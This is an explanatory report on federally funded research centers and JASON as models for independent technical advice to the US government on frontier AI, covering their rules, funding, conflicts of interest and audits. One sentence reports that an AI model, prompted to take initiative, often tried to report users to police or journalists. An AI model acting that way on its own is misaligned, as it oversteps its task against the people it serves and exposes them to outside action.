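# Federally funded research centers and JASON as models for independent technical advice on AI

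## The institutions and the problem they are meant to solve

Federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, are research organizations that the US government pays for and outside contractors run. Each works with a sponsoring federal agency for years or decades and sees government and company data that an ordinary contractor would not. In exchange, it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. FFRDCs include the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a national radio observatory, and several institutes that mostly write policy studies. JASON, a small group of mostly academic scientists who study government problems over the summer, advises some of the same agencies under a much looser arrangement.

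Agencies go to federally funded research centers and JASON when they want technical advice from people who are not also trying to sell them something. Such people are hard to find in artificial intelligence because most of those who know the most capable models best work for the companies that build them. An official who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or whether the military can rely on it, often has to depend on the company selling it for part of the answer.

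### Where the AI expertise sits

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". It argues that the government has the duty to protect national security, but a handful of companies have the deepest knowledge of how models work and where they fail. By contrast, the early internet grew out of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology. The government can still ask a laboratory it funds about nuclear weapons, but frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, come from private developers.

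Funding is also lopsided. Egan and colleagues report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025. In fiscal year 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, received between $10 million and $20 million. This comparison overstates the gap in expertise, since much of the companies' money goes to chips and buildings. But chips matter too, because an adviser without access to computing power can run few experiments of its own, and private companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States.

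As of November 2025, the government had early access to new models only when developers chose to provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements in 2024 that let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test models before release. Google and xAI also had dealings with the government, but the documents they published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with it. Egan and colleagues doubted that the arrangement would last, because openness can hurt a company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. The company was criticized for this, although later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on assessments of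 chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

Companies also cannot judge nuclear risks alone, because some of the knowledge needed to tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one is secret. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to judge whether its models create such risks. A useful adviser on frontier AI would therefore need both an understanding of the models and security clearances. FFRDCs and JASON have long experience with secrets, but it is much less certain that they could get and keep the knowledge of the models.

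Egan and colleagues propose building the missing expertise inside government by giving CAISI $59.2 million a year. Other proposals would rely on an outside center, which is how the United States dealt with several earlier shortages of technical staff.

### Three types of center

The model began during the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers quickly. Officials believed then, and many still do, that federal rules make it hard to recruit and keep technical talent. A contractor's employees fall outside many of those rules, including those on pay and hiring. The government first called these organizations Federal Contract Research Centers and adopted the present name in 1967.

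Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a May 2026 report from the Congressional Research Service, the research office that serves Congress, counted 41 centers with 12 federal agencies as sponsors or co-sponsors. Federal money for research and development (R&D) at the centers came to over $31 billion in fiscal 2024. Their share of all federally funded R&D had grown from 5 percent in fiscal 1953 to 17 percent. (MITRE, which runs six of them, still gives the total as 42, probably because one observatory merged back into another in October 2024.)

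Growth has since stalled. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, the centers spent $31.8 billion on R&D in fiscal 2025, up about a third of one percent, but down after adjusting for inflation. The Energy Department supplied 58 percent of the federal money and the Defense Department about 23 percent.

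The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs into three types, which the official government list also uses. Research and development laboratories invent and prototype technology, then pass it to industry. Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy. Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency specify, choose and test complicated systems that other companies will build, such as satellites or air defenses. The table's spending totals add up the figures for individual centers in the same statistics office's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

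| Type | Centers | R&D spending, fiscal 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | about $27.7 billion | Los Alamos, Lincoln Laboratory |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | about $3.3 billion | MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Aerospace Corporation's center |
| Study and analysis center | 10 | about $0.8 billion | RAND's Project Air Force, the Center for Naval Analyses |

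Most of the $31 billion pays for laboratories, many of which run reactors or accelerators or do weapons work, so the total is a poor measure of how much advice the government buys. Centers that mainly produce analysis receive less than 3 percent of it. Laboratories and engineering centers also give advice, often more technical advice, but they do a great deal of building and testing as well.

The Defense Department sponsors 15 university affiliated research centers. Like FFRDCs, these centers have long-term ties to an agency and duties of objectivity. They must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they are freer than FFRDCs to compete for other contracts.

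### RAND, MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and JASON

RAND, MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory and JASON are the four names that come up most often in this field. RAND and MITRE are nonprofit corporations that each run several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and may do other work outside them. Lincoln Laboratory is a single FFRDC run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and JASON is not an FFRDC.

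According to Gallo, RAND has operated the center now called Project Air Force since 1946. RAND runs three more: the Arroyo Center for the Army, the National Defense Research Institute for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for the Department of Homeland Security. All four are study and analysis centers, which research questions of policy and strategy rather than deliver hardware. Together they spent about $236 million in fiscal 2025, which is small for FFRDCs and doesn't include whatever RAND earns elsewhere.

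MITRE (2026) says it was founded in 1958 as a not-for-profit adviser to government agencies on systems engineering. Its early work was on the country's first air defense system. MITRE (2025) lists six FFRDCs that it operates, including four of the country's five systems engineering centers. They serve the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration, the tax authorities, Homeland Security, the health department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The six centers spent about $2.3 billion in fiscal 2025, two thirds of it at the National Security Engineering Center, which serves the Defense Department. The smallest, a cybersecurity center that spent about $30 million, serves NIST, which also houses CAISI. In spring 2025, FFXnow, a local news site in northern Virginia, reported that MITRE would lay off 442 of its roughly 9,400 employees. A spokesperson blamed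 lost or canceled contracts.

The Air Force, Army and Navy signed the charter for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, Massachusetts, on July 26, 1951, according to *Then and now* in MIT News. The first Soviet atomic test had raised the prospect of bombers crossing the Arctic, and the laboratory's first job was SAGE, a computerized air defense network that covered the continent. Gallo describes the laboratory as a Second World War radar project, apparently confusing it with MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, which did develop radar and which Lincoln Laboratory counts as an ancestor in its own history.

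Today Lincoln designs and tests prototypes, such as radars, satellite links and a small drone interceptor, and passes the designs to the military or to manufacturers. About 4,500 MIT employees and 475 subcontracted staff worked there in fiscal 2025, according to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory* page. The lab spent $1.5 billion on R&D that year, and the Defense Department provided about 94 percent of the federal part. The Pentagon's research and engineering office is the primary sponsor, but the contract is with the Air Force.

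JASON is much smaller than any of these. Physicists set it up in 1960, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to draw a younger generation of academic scientists into defense problems. The name comes from the hero of Greek myth and is not an acronym. JASON has between 30 and 60 members. Theoretical physicists are the largest group, and the rest include biologists, chemists, oceanographers, mathematicians and computer scientists. Existing members choose new ones. Its main sponsors have been the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, and much of what it writes for them stays secret. Because JASON has no large organization of its own, another body has always handled its contract, first the Institute for Defense Analyses, then SRI, and later MITRE.

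### Two kinds of independence

All of these bodies advertise their independence, but the word covers two different things, and a body can easily have one without the other. An adviser is independent of sellers if it has no stake in the products or companies on which it advises. It is independent of its sponsor if it can tell the agency that pays it something the agency does not want to hear, and survive doing so.

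Lincoln's work on an IBM chip is an example of independence from sellers. The laboratory has been evaluating NorthPole, a processor that IBM designed to run AI programs, by flying it over Cape Cod on a radar test aircraft to detect vehicles on the ground. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), the chip found the test vehicles accurately and used much less power than other commercial AI processors. IBM would like customers to believe this, so it matters who did the measuring. MIT runs Lincoln on what it calls a "no-loss, no-gain" basis. The laboratory may not compete with private industry, and it has no chip business that would profit from either result.

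Lincoln Laboratory is barred from competing with companies, but some of its advisers have ties to them. MIT's president appoints an advisory board that reviews the direction of the laboratory's programs twice a year, and its 2025 members included serving directors of General Dynamics and Textron, both defense contractors. Their presence is not evidence of biased work, and people who know the industry may well ask better questions.

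JASON's break with DARPA is a better guide to independence from the sponsor. In 2002 DARPA was one of JASON's main sponsors, and other agencies paid JASON through it. DARPA wanted JASON to accept three new members it had chosen. JASON refused, DARPA cut its ties, and after some months of letters and negotiation a more senior Pentagon office took over the funding. The dispute was over membership rather than a finding, but an unwelcome finding would also require members willing to refuse the sponsor and another office willing to fund the group.

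An FFRDC's funding helps protect its advice from the influence of sellers, but not from that of its sponsor. Businesses supplied $257 million of the centers' R&D money in fiscal 2025, under 1 percent of the total, and RAND's four centers reported none. These figures cover only the centers. As Gallo points out, the ban on competing with industry for federal research contracts does not extend to a parent organization's other work, so a parent can have commercial ties that its FFRDC lacks. The government therefore has to supply almost all of the centers' money, and for some centers a single department does. Project Air Force spent $55 million in fiscal 2025, all of it from the department it advises.

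## What the rules require

Every FFRDC operates under a few pages of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.77, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), adds a longer set of rules for the ten centers the department sponsors. Both sets of rules, like the centers' funding, protect a center from companies better than from its sponsor.

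### The regulation and its replacement

According to Gallo, a November 1967 memorandum from the head of a federal science council required a federally funded research center to work under the government's direction, get at least 70 percent of its funding from the government, and have an average budget of at least $500,000 a year. Its seven criteria did not cover conflicts of interest or competition with private companies. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy revised the rules in 1984, and since 1990 they have been in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

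The government is now replacing that section. A 2025 executive order called for limiting the FAR to provisions required by statute or necessary for sound procurement. The FAR Council, the interagency group in charge of the regulation, then posted a shorter Part 35 in *FAR Overhaul*, with the FFRDC rules in sections 35.401 to 35.409. Agencies can follow the new text before it is final by issuing a "class deviation", a standing exception to the official version. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, issued *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, under which its contracting officers have used the new text since February 1, 2026.

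Virtually all agencies have adopted the rewritten parts in this way, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council proposed a new Part 35 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for a final rule. In the meantime, section 35.017 remains codified, but agencies follow its replacement. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, a line-by-line comparison, shows that FFRDCs keep nearly all their old privileges and duties, with some changes to the wording on competition.

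### What a center gets and what it gives up

An FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research or development need that "cannot be met as effectively" by the government's own staff or by other contractors. Agencies can award FFRDC contracts without full competition, and this condition limits such awards to work that others would do less well. Each task must also fit the center's stated purpose. AI developers can probably test their own models with more skill than an outside center could, so to meet the effectiveness condition, an agency would have to argue that no company can supply independent judgment of its own product.

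The center's special access extends to suppliers' proprietary data and to government employees and facilities. Someone advising the Air Force on a satellite, for example, needs to see the manufacturer's records of costs and failed tests to avoid relying on the manufacturer's word. But the provision covers only what the government can share. It gives a center no power to demand anything from a company, so an AI developer that has kept its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private can continue to withhold them.

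Other laws can also restrict access. In the defense act for fiscal 2017, Congress authorized a pilot program, mentioned in Instruction 5000.77, that let the Defense Department give participating centers sensitive information under set conditions. The program was due to expire in December 2020. Its creation suggests that the regulation had not already settled the question of access.

An FFRDC must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence" and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. Business ties are easier to inspect than objectivity, and the duty to disclose lets the sponsor look for them. The Department of Defense defines a conflict broadly, to include past, present and currently planned interests that the organization holds directly or through a client or a financial relationship. A center that helped build a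 model last year, or plans to build one next year, could therefore have a conflict when judging a rival model today. The regulation requires the center to disclose its affairs only to its sponsor, not to Congress, the public or the companies whose products it evaluates.

Companies can tolerate all this because an FFRDC may not use its privileged access to compete with the private sector. Its sponsoring agreement, which sets its purpose and limits, must also bar it from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. A radar manufacturer can show Lincoln Laboratory an unfinished design without worrying that Lincoln will bid against it for the production contract. The rewrite made the first rule firmer. Section 35.017 said only that it was "not the Government's intent" for centers to use their access to compete, but under the new text they "must not".

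The Pentagon's class deviation keeps an exception that lets three defense laboratories compete by responding to solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or technology transfer. The three are Lincoln, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and a communications and computing center that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs. A company that shares an early research idea with one of them therefore has less protection than one that shares a finished product.

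The exemption for parent organizations is a larger gap, and the rewrite may have widened it. Section 35.017 let agencies extend the ban to parents, but in the new version the restriction "does not apply" to them. Agencies may still be able to impose limits, because sponsoring agreements can include other provisions as needed, but a parent that objects now has a better argument.

The FAR allows industrial firms as well as nonprofits to operate an FFRDC, provided the firm keeps the center autonomous or sets it up as a separate unit. Under this rule, a company that sells AI could run a center that advises the government on AI. The government would have to rely on the conflict-of-interest clause to exclude such a company.

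### Five years at a time

A sponsoring agreement can last up to five years. After a review, the sponsor can renew it for up to five more, with no limit on the number of renewals. Gallo notes that the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The regulation encourages long relationships because they attract good staff and help a center stay current in its field, understand its sponsor and respond quickly.

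Long contracts should also encourage candor. An adviser with four years left on its contract has less reason to please the client than one with six months left, because it can deliver bad news and still have time to repair the relationship. Staff with years of access also learn where an agency's problems lie, so their criticism is better informed. But a center that depends on one department cannot easily replace it, so it has more to lose at renewal than a consulting firm with fifty clients.

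The sponsor also controls the review, so an agency that resented a center's advice would still judge that center's independence. The sponsor must consider whether the need still exists, whether someone else could meet it, how well the center manages costs, and whether the center has remained objective and independent. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to continue the sponsorship.

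At the Defense Department, the under secretary for research and engineering must also approve every review. The Air Force's acquisition office sponsors RAND's Project Air Force, so an official from outside that service has to agree. But the under secretary is also the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, so the extra approval adds little for them.

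Two provisions give a center some protection from its sponsor. An agency that decides to drop an FFRDC must tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take over. JASON survived in 2002 by finding a new patron, but it had to do so without such a rule. Sponsors must also maintain "reasonable continuity" in their support, though only as far as this suits the agency's needs. Neither provision forbids an agency from punishing a center for an unwelcome finding, which it can do without ending the agreement by ordering less work.

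### The Defense Department's additions

Under Instruction 5000.77, a Pentagon office that wants a study first writes a project description covering the research design, schedule, expected products and the data the center will need. The office must also justify using an FFRDC instead of another source. It may discuss the draft with several centers but cannot pass one center's ideas to another without written consent. The center's primary sponsor must then approve the task before it goes on contract. Work for other federal agencies needs the same approval and must not harm the center's work for the Defense Department.

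The sponsor must approve every task, which keeps centers from taking on work that ordinary contractors could do but also lets the sponsor block studies it doesn't want done. The main exception is independent research, which a center may pursue with the sponsor's knowledge but without its explicit direction. A center could use this exception to learn about new AI models before any office ordered a study, as long as its contract or another agreement set aside the resources.

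Each sponsoring agreement must also describe how the department will review work before publication, but the instruction doesn't specify a deadline or the grounds on which a reviewer may object. Centers must send their results to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's archive of research reports, with exceptions for Top Secret and certain other classified documents. The archive helps other offices find studies that a sponsor would rather ignore, but it doesn't guarantee public access.

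FFRDC employees may help with policy, purchasing plans and choosing among bidders, but only government officials may make decisions that belong to the government. A center could test an AI model and recommend against buying it, but could not block the purchase.

**Staff-years.** Congress limits how much defense work the centers can do, measured in staff-years of technical effort, each nominally 1,810 paid hours of professional work. An undated Department of Defense web page, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, lists a ceiling of 6,053 staff-years, of which the five study and analysis centers share 1,148. Sponsors usually ask for far more than the ceiling allows. Work funded by the intelligence budgets has separate limits.

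The ceiling on staff-years makes it hard to build a large AI group quickly inside a defense FFRDC. Unless Congress raises the ceiling or a sponsor shifts staff-years from another center, each staff-year spent on AI is one less for other work. Hiring outside experts as consultants doesn't avoid the ceiling, because their hours count too. Each allocation also comes with a limit on funding, so a center that needs a lot of computing power might run short of money before staff-years. Work that another department pays for does not count toward the ceiling, so Commerce, for example, could buy AI research from a defense center if the center's sponsor agreed.

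**New centers.** Since 1993 the yearly defense appropriations acts have barred the Defense Department from using their money to establish a new FFRDC. A permanent statute, which the FAR repeats, lets the department fund a center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, once it has sent Congress a report on the center's purpose and waited 60 days. The yearly ban matters more in practice, because Congress would have to lift it or make an exception for a new defense center for AI. The ban covers only defense appropriations, so it would not stop another department from funding its own center.

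**Parent organizations.** The instruction partly closes the gap in the FAR's rules on parent organizations. The parent of a defense FFRDC may work for public bodies and nonprofits, including the foundations that have funded RAND. The department will not normally authorize the parent to work for companies. If the sponsor makes an exception, the work must benefit the FFRDC's mission and must not be exclusive to one client. No outside work may compete with the center's core tasks, create an actual or apparent conflict of interest, or exploit information that the parent has only because it runs the center.

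These limits apply to RAND and MITRE as whole corporations, because both run defense centers. To protect academic freedom, the department does not require universities to disclose their activities outside the FFRDC, though it reserves the right to close the center if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose. MIT could therefore have research agreements with several AI developers without reporting them to Lincoln's sponsor. The limits do not apply to an organization that runs centers only for civilian agencies. If Commerce created an AI center and chose an operator with no defense FFRDC, it would have to write similar limits into its own agreement.

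These restrictions limit what the parent can earn, so the department may pay it a fee on top of its costs, for example to provide working capital or buy equipment.

### What staff must disclose

A center can be formally free of conflicts of interest while the people who write its reports own shares in the companies they assess. The Department of Defense therefore requires RAND, MITRE, MIT and the other parent organizations of defense FFRDCs to have an organization-wide conflict-of-interest policy, train staff in it, and audit compliance. The parent must report any conflict to the sponsor as soon as someone identifies it, and each year must list all conflicts and how it resolved them.

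The policy must cover anyone who could materially influence findings that affect outside interests, including executives, trustees, consultants and subcontractors' employees. Each year they file a statement of their financial interests, including any stocks, options or bonds in a single company worth more than $15,000 at the end of the period. Diversified mutual funds don't count. An ethics office must then confirm that nobody has an interest that could diminish their objectivity. Alternatively, the parent may check for conflicts task by task.

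Under the instruction, the parent can choose how to resolve a conflict, for example by having the person sell the shares or by moving them to another project. Either remedy could cause trouble for AI. Someone who has spent three years at a developer has the experience that a center most needs, but may also hold shares or options in the developer worth far more than $15,000. Keeping that person away from any study of the former employer would waste much of that experience. Requiring a sale could make recruitment harder still, especially if the shares are difficult to sell.

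The disclosure rules also focus mainly on what people own now. A researcher who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to judge its model leniently, even with no shares to report. The instruction's definition of a personal conflict includes this case because it covers anyone who might lack objectivity or appear to. But the instruction sets no waiting period before an employee can join a company whose product they evaluated.

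Another rule, which the Pentagon's class deviation repeats from past appropriations acts, bars the department from funding an FFRDC if one of its directors or trustees also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor. The ban does not apply if the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for board members. An AI company with a Pentagon contract would count as a defense contractor under this rule. Lincoln's advisory board, which includes serving directors of General Dynamics and Textron, seems to fall outside the rule because it mentions only boards of directors and trustees.

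### An example: a developer shares its weights

Suppose the Defense Department wants to know whether an unreleased model could help an attacker break into military networks. The developer agrees to give MITRE's National Security Engineering Center the model's weights and its own test results. MITRE's staff would run the model on secure computers, repeat some of the tests and try attacks of their own.

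The Defense Department would have to pay for a defense FFRDC's work. These centers may not do commercial work, which includes work on behalf of a company that adds to the company's profit or competitive advantage. A developer would gain such an advantage if it could advertise a good result from MITRE, so it probably could not hire the center directly. Outside the Defense Department, the FAR lets each sponsor decide whether its center may accept work from others.

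| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | What it does in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on competing for federal contracts | The developer | The center cannot use the weights to build a rival model and sell it to the government |
| Limits on the parent's other work | The developer | MITRE cannot use what its center learned to win business elsewhere |
| Protection of proprietary information | The developer | MITRE must have rules against disclosure, and its contract must require cybersecurity and the reporting of incidents |
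| Freedom from organizational conflicts | The government | The center cannot have a stake in the developer or one of its rivals |
| Staff financial statements | The government | An evaluator with more than $15,000 of the developer's stock must report it |
| Disclosure to the sponsor | The government | The department can see how the center did the work and whom it dealt with |

The developer would worry most about theft, because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without permission, and the developer could not take the copy back. The FFRDC rules require "adequate" cybersecurity, but they set no standard for protecting weights and provide no compensation for their loss. The developer would need a separate agreement on where MITRE could store the weights, who could access them and when MITRE had to delete them.

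The rules also protect the developer from competitors much better than from the government. Because the center must disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the developer should assume that the Pentagon will learn about any serious weakness in the model. The Pentagon may be negotiating a price with the developer as a customer, and other agencies may have legal powers over the company. Egan and colleagues reported that lawyers advised one developer to stay out of government risk assessments for similar reasons. No FFRDC rule limits what an agency may do with a bad result, and the developer has no right to see the findings first or to answer them.

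Departing staff would take some knowledge with them. An evaluator who had studied the model closely could join a competing developer a month later. A confidentiality agreement could forbid the evaluator to hand over documents, but the evaluator would still remember roughly which training methods had worked.

The government would also face risks, because FFRDC rules bind the center and not the company. They don't guarantee that the developer has provided the weights of the version it will release, or that it has shared all of its test results. MITRE could check some of this by rerunning the tests, if it had enough computing power. But if the developer disliked the first report, it could decline to provide its next model, and neither MITRE nor the Pentagon could use the FFRDC rules to make it cooperate.

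## What audits and reviews found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has checked for decades whether FFRDCs and their sponsors follow the rules. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) examined whether the Pentagon kept its centers to appropriate work and protected their objectivity. Later audits examined both issues again. Advisory boards and a trade association argued that private companies should do much of the centers' work.

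### Conflicts of interest

For GAO's *Federal Research* (2008), auditors visited eight centers sponsored by the departments of Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Homeland Security. All four departments banned organizational conflicts of interest, but only Defense and Energy specified which personal conflicts the operators' policies had to cover. The company running HHS's cancer laboratory required about a fifth of its employees to report outside activities, which were judged by whether they conflicted with the company's interests. GAO recommended more specific rules, and HHS and Homeland Security agreed.

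The president of one of the Defense Department's centers resigned after Congress and the public questioned an apparent conflict of interest. A department lawyer then judged the existing policies adequate but advised strengthening them. The department tightened its own policy only in January 2007.

GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) compared the conflict-of-interest policies of the Pentagon's five study and analysis centers with the department's rules and drew on interviews with the centers' staff. All five centers' policies and practices followed the rules. At RAND, for example, one employee who inherited stock during a project sold it, and another left a project because a spouse did commercial work in the same area. Four of the written policies did not explicitly require yearly training on conflicts, though the centers said they provided it.

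The centers evidently have working procedures, but GAO relied largely on documents and the centers' own accounts, so it could not tell how many conflicts the centers miss. Pentagon officials told GAO that a sponsor's control over a center's business affairs can reduce the risk of organizational conflicts. That control also makes the center more dependent on its sponsor.

### How sponsors judge their centers

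Sponsors judge the centers mainly by asking the offices that ordered the work. The Air Force, for example, has its offices rate the value of RAND's projects from 1 to 10. When the Army reviewed RAND's Arroyo Center in 2014, it reported overwhelmingly positive answers on whether the work had been worth the effort.

The five-yearly reviews also give examples of useful studies. The Air Force's 2015 review of Project Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples. In one, a 2010 study, RAND recommended consolidating aircraft repair facilities, and the Air Force said this advice had helped it save up to $300 million a year. The advice may well have been worth that much, but examples that a center picks for its own review are weak evidence of how useful its typical work is.

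Neither the Pentagon nor the sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the centers' recommendations. Project Air Force began tracking its own recommendations in 2015. Some officials cautioned that a count of recommendations would miss much of the studies' value, because many studies set out options or explain a problem without recommending anything.

GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) examined all ten defense centers. The sponsors of six said they struggled to measure effectiveness because a study's results might take years to appear or be hard to quantify. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which oversees the whole program, was guaranteed to see the sponsors' yearly performance assessments only in the full reviews, which might be five years apart. When the office asked for spending figures on individual projects, some sponsors sent less detail than it wanted.

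GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to share performance information every year, and the department agreed. In September 2025 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a revised instruction planned for that fiscal year. In May 2026 Gallo still suggested that Congress could order the change.

In October 2024 GAO reported that survey response rates at two Homeland Security centers had ranged from 43 to 100 percent in recent years. The office in charge had not assessed the risks of relying on incomplete surveys or fully analyzed the written comments. Five of the department's components also have their own research budgets, but according to Executive Gov (2024) they did not have to share their projects with the directorate that checks for duplicate research.

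Client ratings can also discourage candor. One defense sponsor told GAO that a score of three or lower out of five leads to a discussion with the center about corrective action. This is a sensible response to late or careless work, but an office can also give a low score because it dislikes a finding.

Congress also supports some centers. For fiscal 2008, it directed $31 million to Project Air Force and $30 million to Lincoln Laboratory's research program, and two defense centers carried out 16 studies at Congress's request that year. But GAO reported that program offices still supplied 97 percent of the defense centers' funding.

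### Could private companies do the work?

Of the four departments in the 2008 audit, only Defense consistently awarded its FFRDC contracts without competition. The law allows this if the department justifies it. In 2022, GAO found that every sponsor had looked for alternatives before renewing. Some of the searches were not very demanding. The Software Engineering Institute's sponsor asked 91 offices that already used the center whether they had found a feasible substitute, and concluded that there was none. Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor gathered better evidence by convening a panel of independent technical experts.

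The Navy hired an outside firm to find alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses. The firm started with 1,645 candidates and cut them to 21, all of which could do the work in their own fields. The Navy kept its center because none of them covered every field. An agency that requires one organization to cover every field will usually find that only its existing center qualifies. In six of the ten justifications that GAO read, agencies acknowledged that other organizations could meet some of the requirements.

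The strongest criticism of this practice came from a task force of the Defense Science Board (1997), which advises the secretary of defense. The task force heard from every defense FFRDC and its sponsors, and from companies such as McKinsey. It concluded unanimously that much of the centers' work was good but did not need to be done by an FFRDC. There was no commercial space industry when the Aerospace Corporation began in 1960, but there was a large one by the 1990s. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to use resources efficiently, had spread from the military to car rental companies.

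The task force wanted to limit the centers to work that only they could do and open the rest to competition. It recommended that the Pentagon close any center that then became too small to keep up its skills. These recommendations applied mainly to the study and engineering centers. The task force put off its final advice on the three laboratories until it had reviewed the university affiliated research centers. It worried most about software and communications, where it thought a lack of competition gave the centers too little reason to follow advances in private industry, a concern that also applies to AI.

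The board's chairman said senior Pentagon users had "unusually strong adverse reactions" to the report, and attached summary comments from the under secretary for acquisition and technology. The users knew the work well, but they also stood to lose a convenient way of buying it.

The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, made similar arguments in 2012. Gallo writes that it claimed private firms were at least as good as FFRDCs at systems engineering, and that a 2009 law on weapons buying had produced many firms without conflicts of interest. Although the council's members would gain from taking over the work, it conceded that FFRDCs had specialized laboratories and test facilities that contractors lacked.

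The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, wrote in 2016 that companies could now provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. It still saw good reasons to use the centers in many cases, including avoiding conflicts of interest, access to companies' confidential information, and long experience. The first two reasons would be especially strong for evaluating frontier models.

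Competition for laboratory contracts has a mixed record at the Energy Department, which began putting more of them out to bid in the 1990s, partly because Congress insisted. In 2009 the department reported that new contractors mostly had not outperformed the old ones, and that improvements might have come without competition. A single competition took about 18 months of department staff time, and each bidder spent an estimated $3 million to $5 million.

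This finding is weaker than it looks. Of the 13 competitions that GAO had counted by 2008, the existing contractor won two outright and belonged to the winning team in eight more. Only three laboratories got an entirely different operator, so the department had little chance to see what new management could do. The competitions were also for running an entire laboratory, while the Defense Science Board's task force had wanted competition for individual pieces of work. A competition can also draw only one bidder, as happened when the health department put its cancer laboratory out to bid in 2001.

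### Too little control, or too much

Critics have accused the Energy Department both of overseeing its laboratories too little and of controlling them too tightly. Much of the evidence for too little oversight comes from Los Alamos. According to Gallo, two computer hard drives disappeared there in 2000. In 2004 the laboratory shut for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after the mishandling of classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student. In 2016 an investigation found that the laboratory had mishandled hazardous waste, and nine workers were injured during maintenance on an electrical substation.

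Such incidents helped bring closer scrutiny from Congress. GAO has listed the department's contract management as at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, though in 2009 it narrowed the listing to nuclear security and environmental cleanup. In 2018 the department gave the Los Alamos contract to a new partnership because of concerns that included health and safety. The partnership included the University of California, which had also helped run the laboratory under the old contract.

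These failures show that a long relationship with a sponsor doesn't guarantee good security, though not that Los Alamos gave bad scientific advice. Security would matter to a developer deciding whether to hand over a model's weights.

In 2013 the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, three think tanks with quite different politics, made the opposite complaint. They wrote that officials were approving and rechecking decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers. Hundreds of department employees worked in offices at the laboratories, which added delay and cost. The think tanks wanted the department to set goals, provide money and let each laboratory choose its methods. If a laboratory failed, the department could restrict it or fire its contractor without writing new rules for all the others.

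The department had already begun to loosen some controls. Since 2002 it had been moving from checking laboratories' individual activities to checking the systems they use to find their own problems. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises agencies on management, urged caution because some of these systems were less developed than others.

The two complaints are partly compatible. An agency can inspect a laboratory's security and safety closely without influencing its conclusions. Requiring approval for each research decision is a greater threat to independence because officials could block work that might embarrass them.

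Pentagon oversight had a similar weakness in the 1990s. The Defense Science Board found that generals and senior civil servants were supervising study plans and that the centers faced numerous audits. But few reviewers pressed the question of whether someone else could do the work better.

### Mission creep

Mission creep is the spread of a center's work beyond its original purpose, into new fields or to new clients. In 1995 an Energy Department task force warned the national laboratories against expanding into areas where universities, companies or other agencies already did the work as well or better. In 1997 the Defense Science Board's task force pointed out that Lincoln Laboratory had achieved the particular air defense goal it was set up for.

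Agencies try to limit how far the centers' work spreads by approving research plans and individual projects. The Energy Department's Office of Science also requires an in-depth review when a laboratory's outside work passes a threshold tied to its operating budget. In the 1990s, Congress limited the staff-years of work that defense centers could do for the Pentagon because it thought the Pentagon was using the centers inefficiently. By 2008 the defense budget had grown about 40 percent since the early 1990s, but the ceilings had stayed steady, so the department was delaying or turning away suitable work. The ceilings don't cover work for other departments, so a center can still grow by finding new clients.

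However, a center that never enters a new field will eventually become obsolete. The task force that wanted narrower missions also worried that the centers might be falling behind in software. To take up frontier AI, any existing center would have to expand its work, and its sponsor would have to justify the expansion as a proper use of the center.

### Was the advice right?

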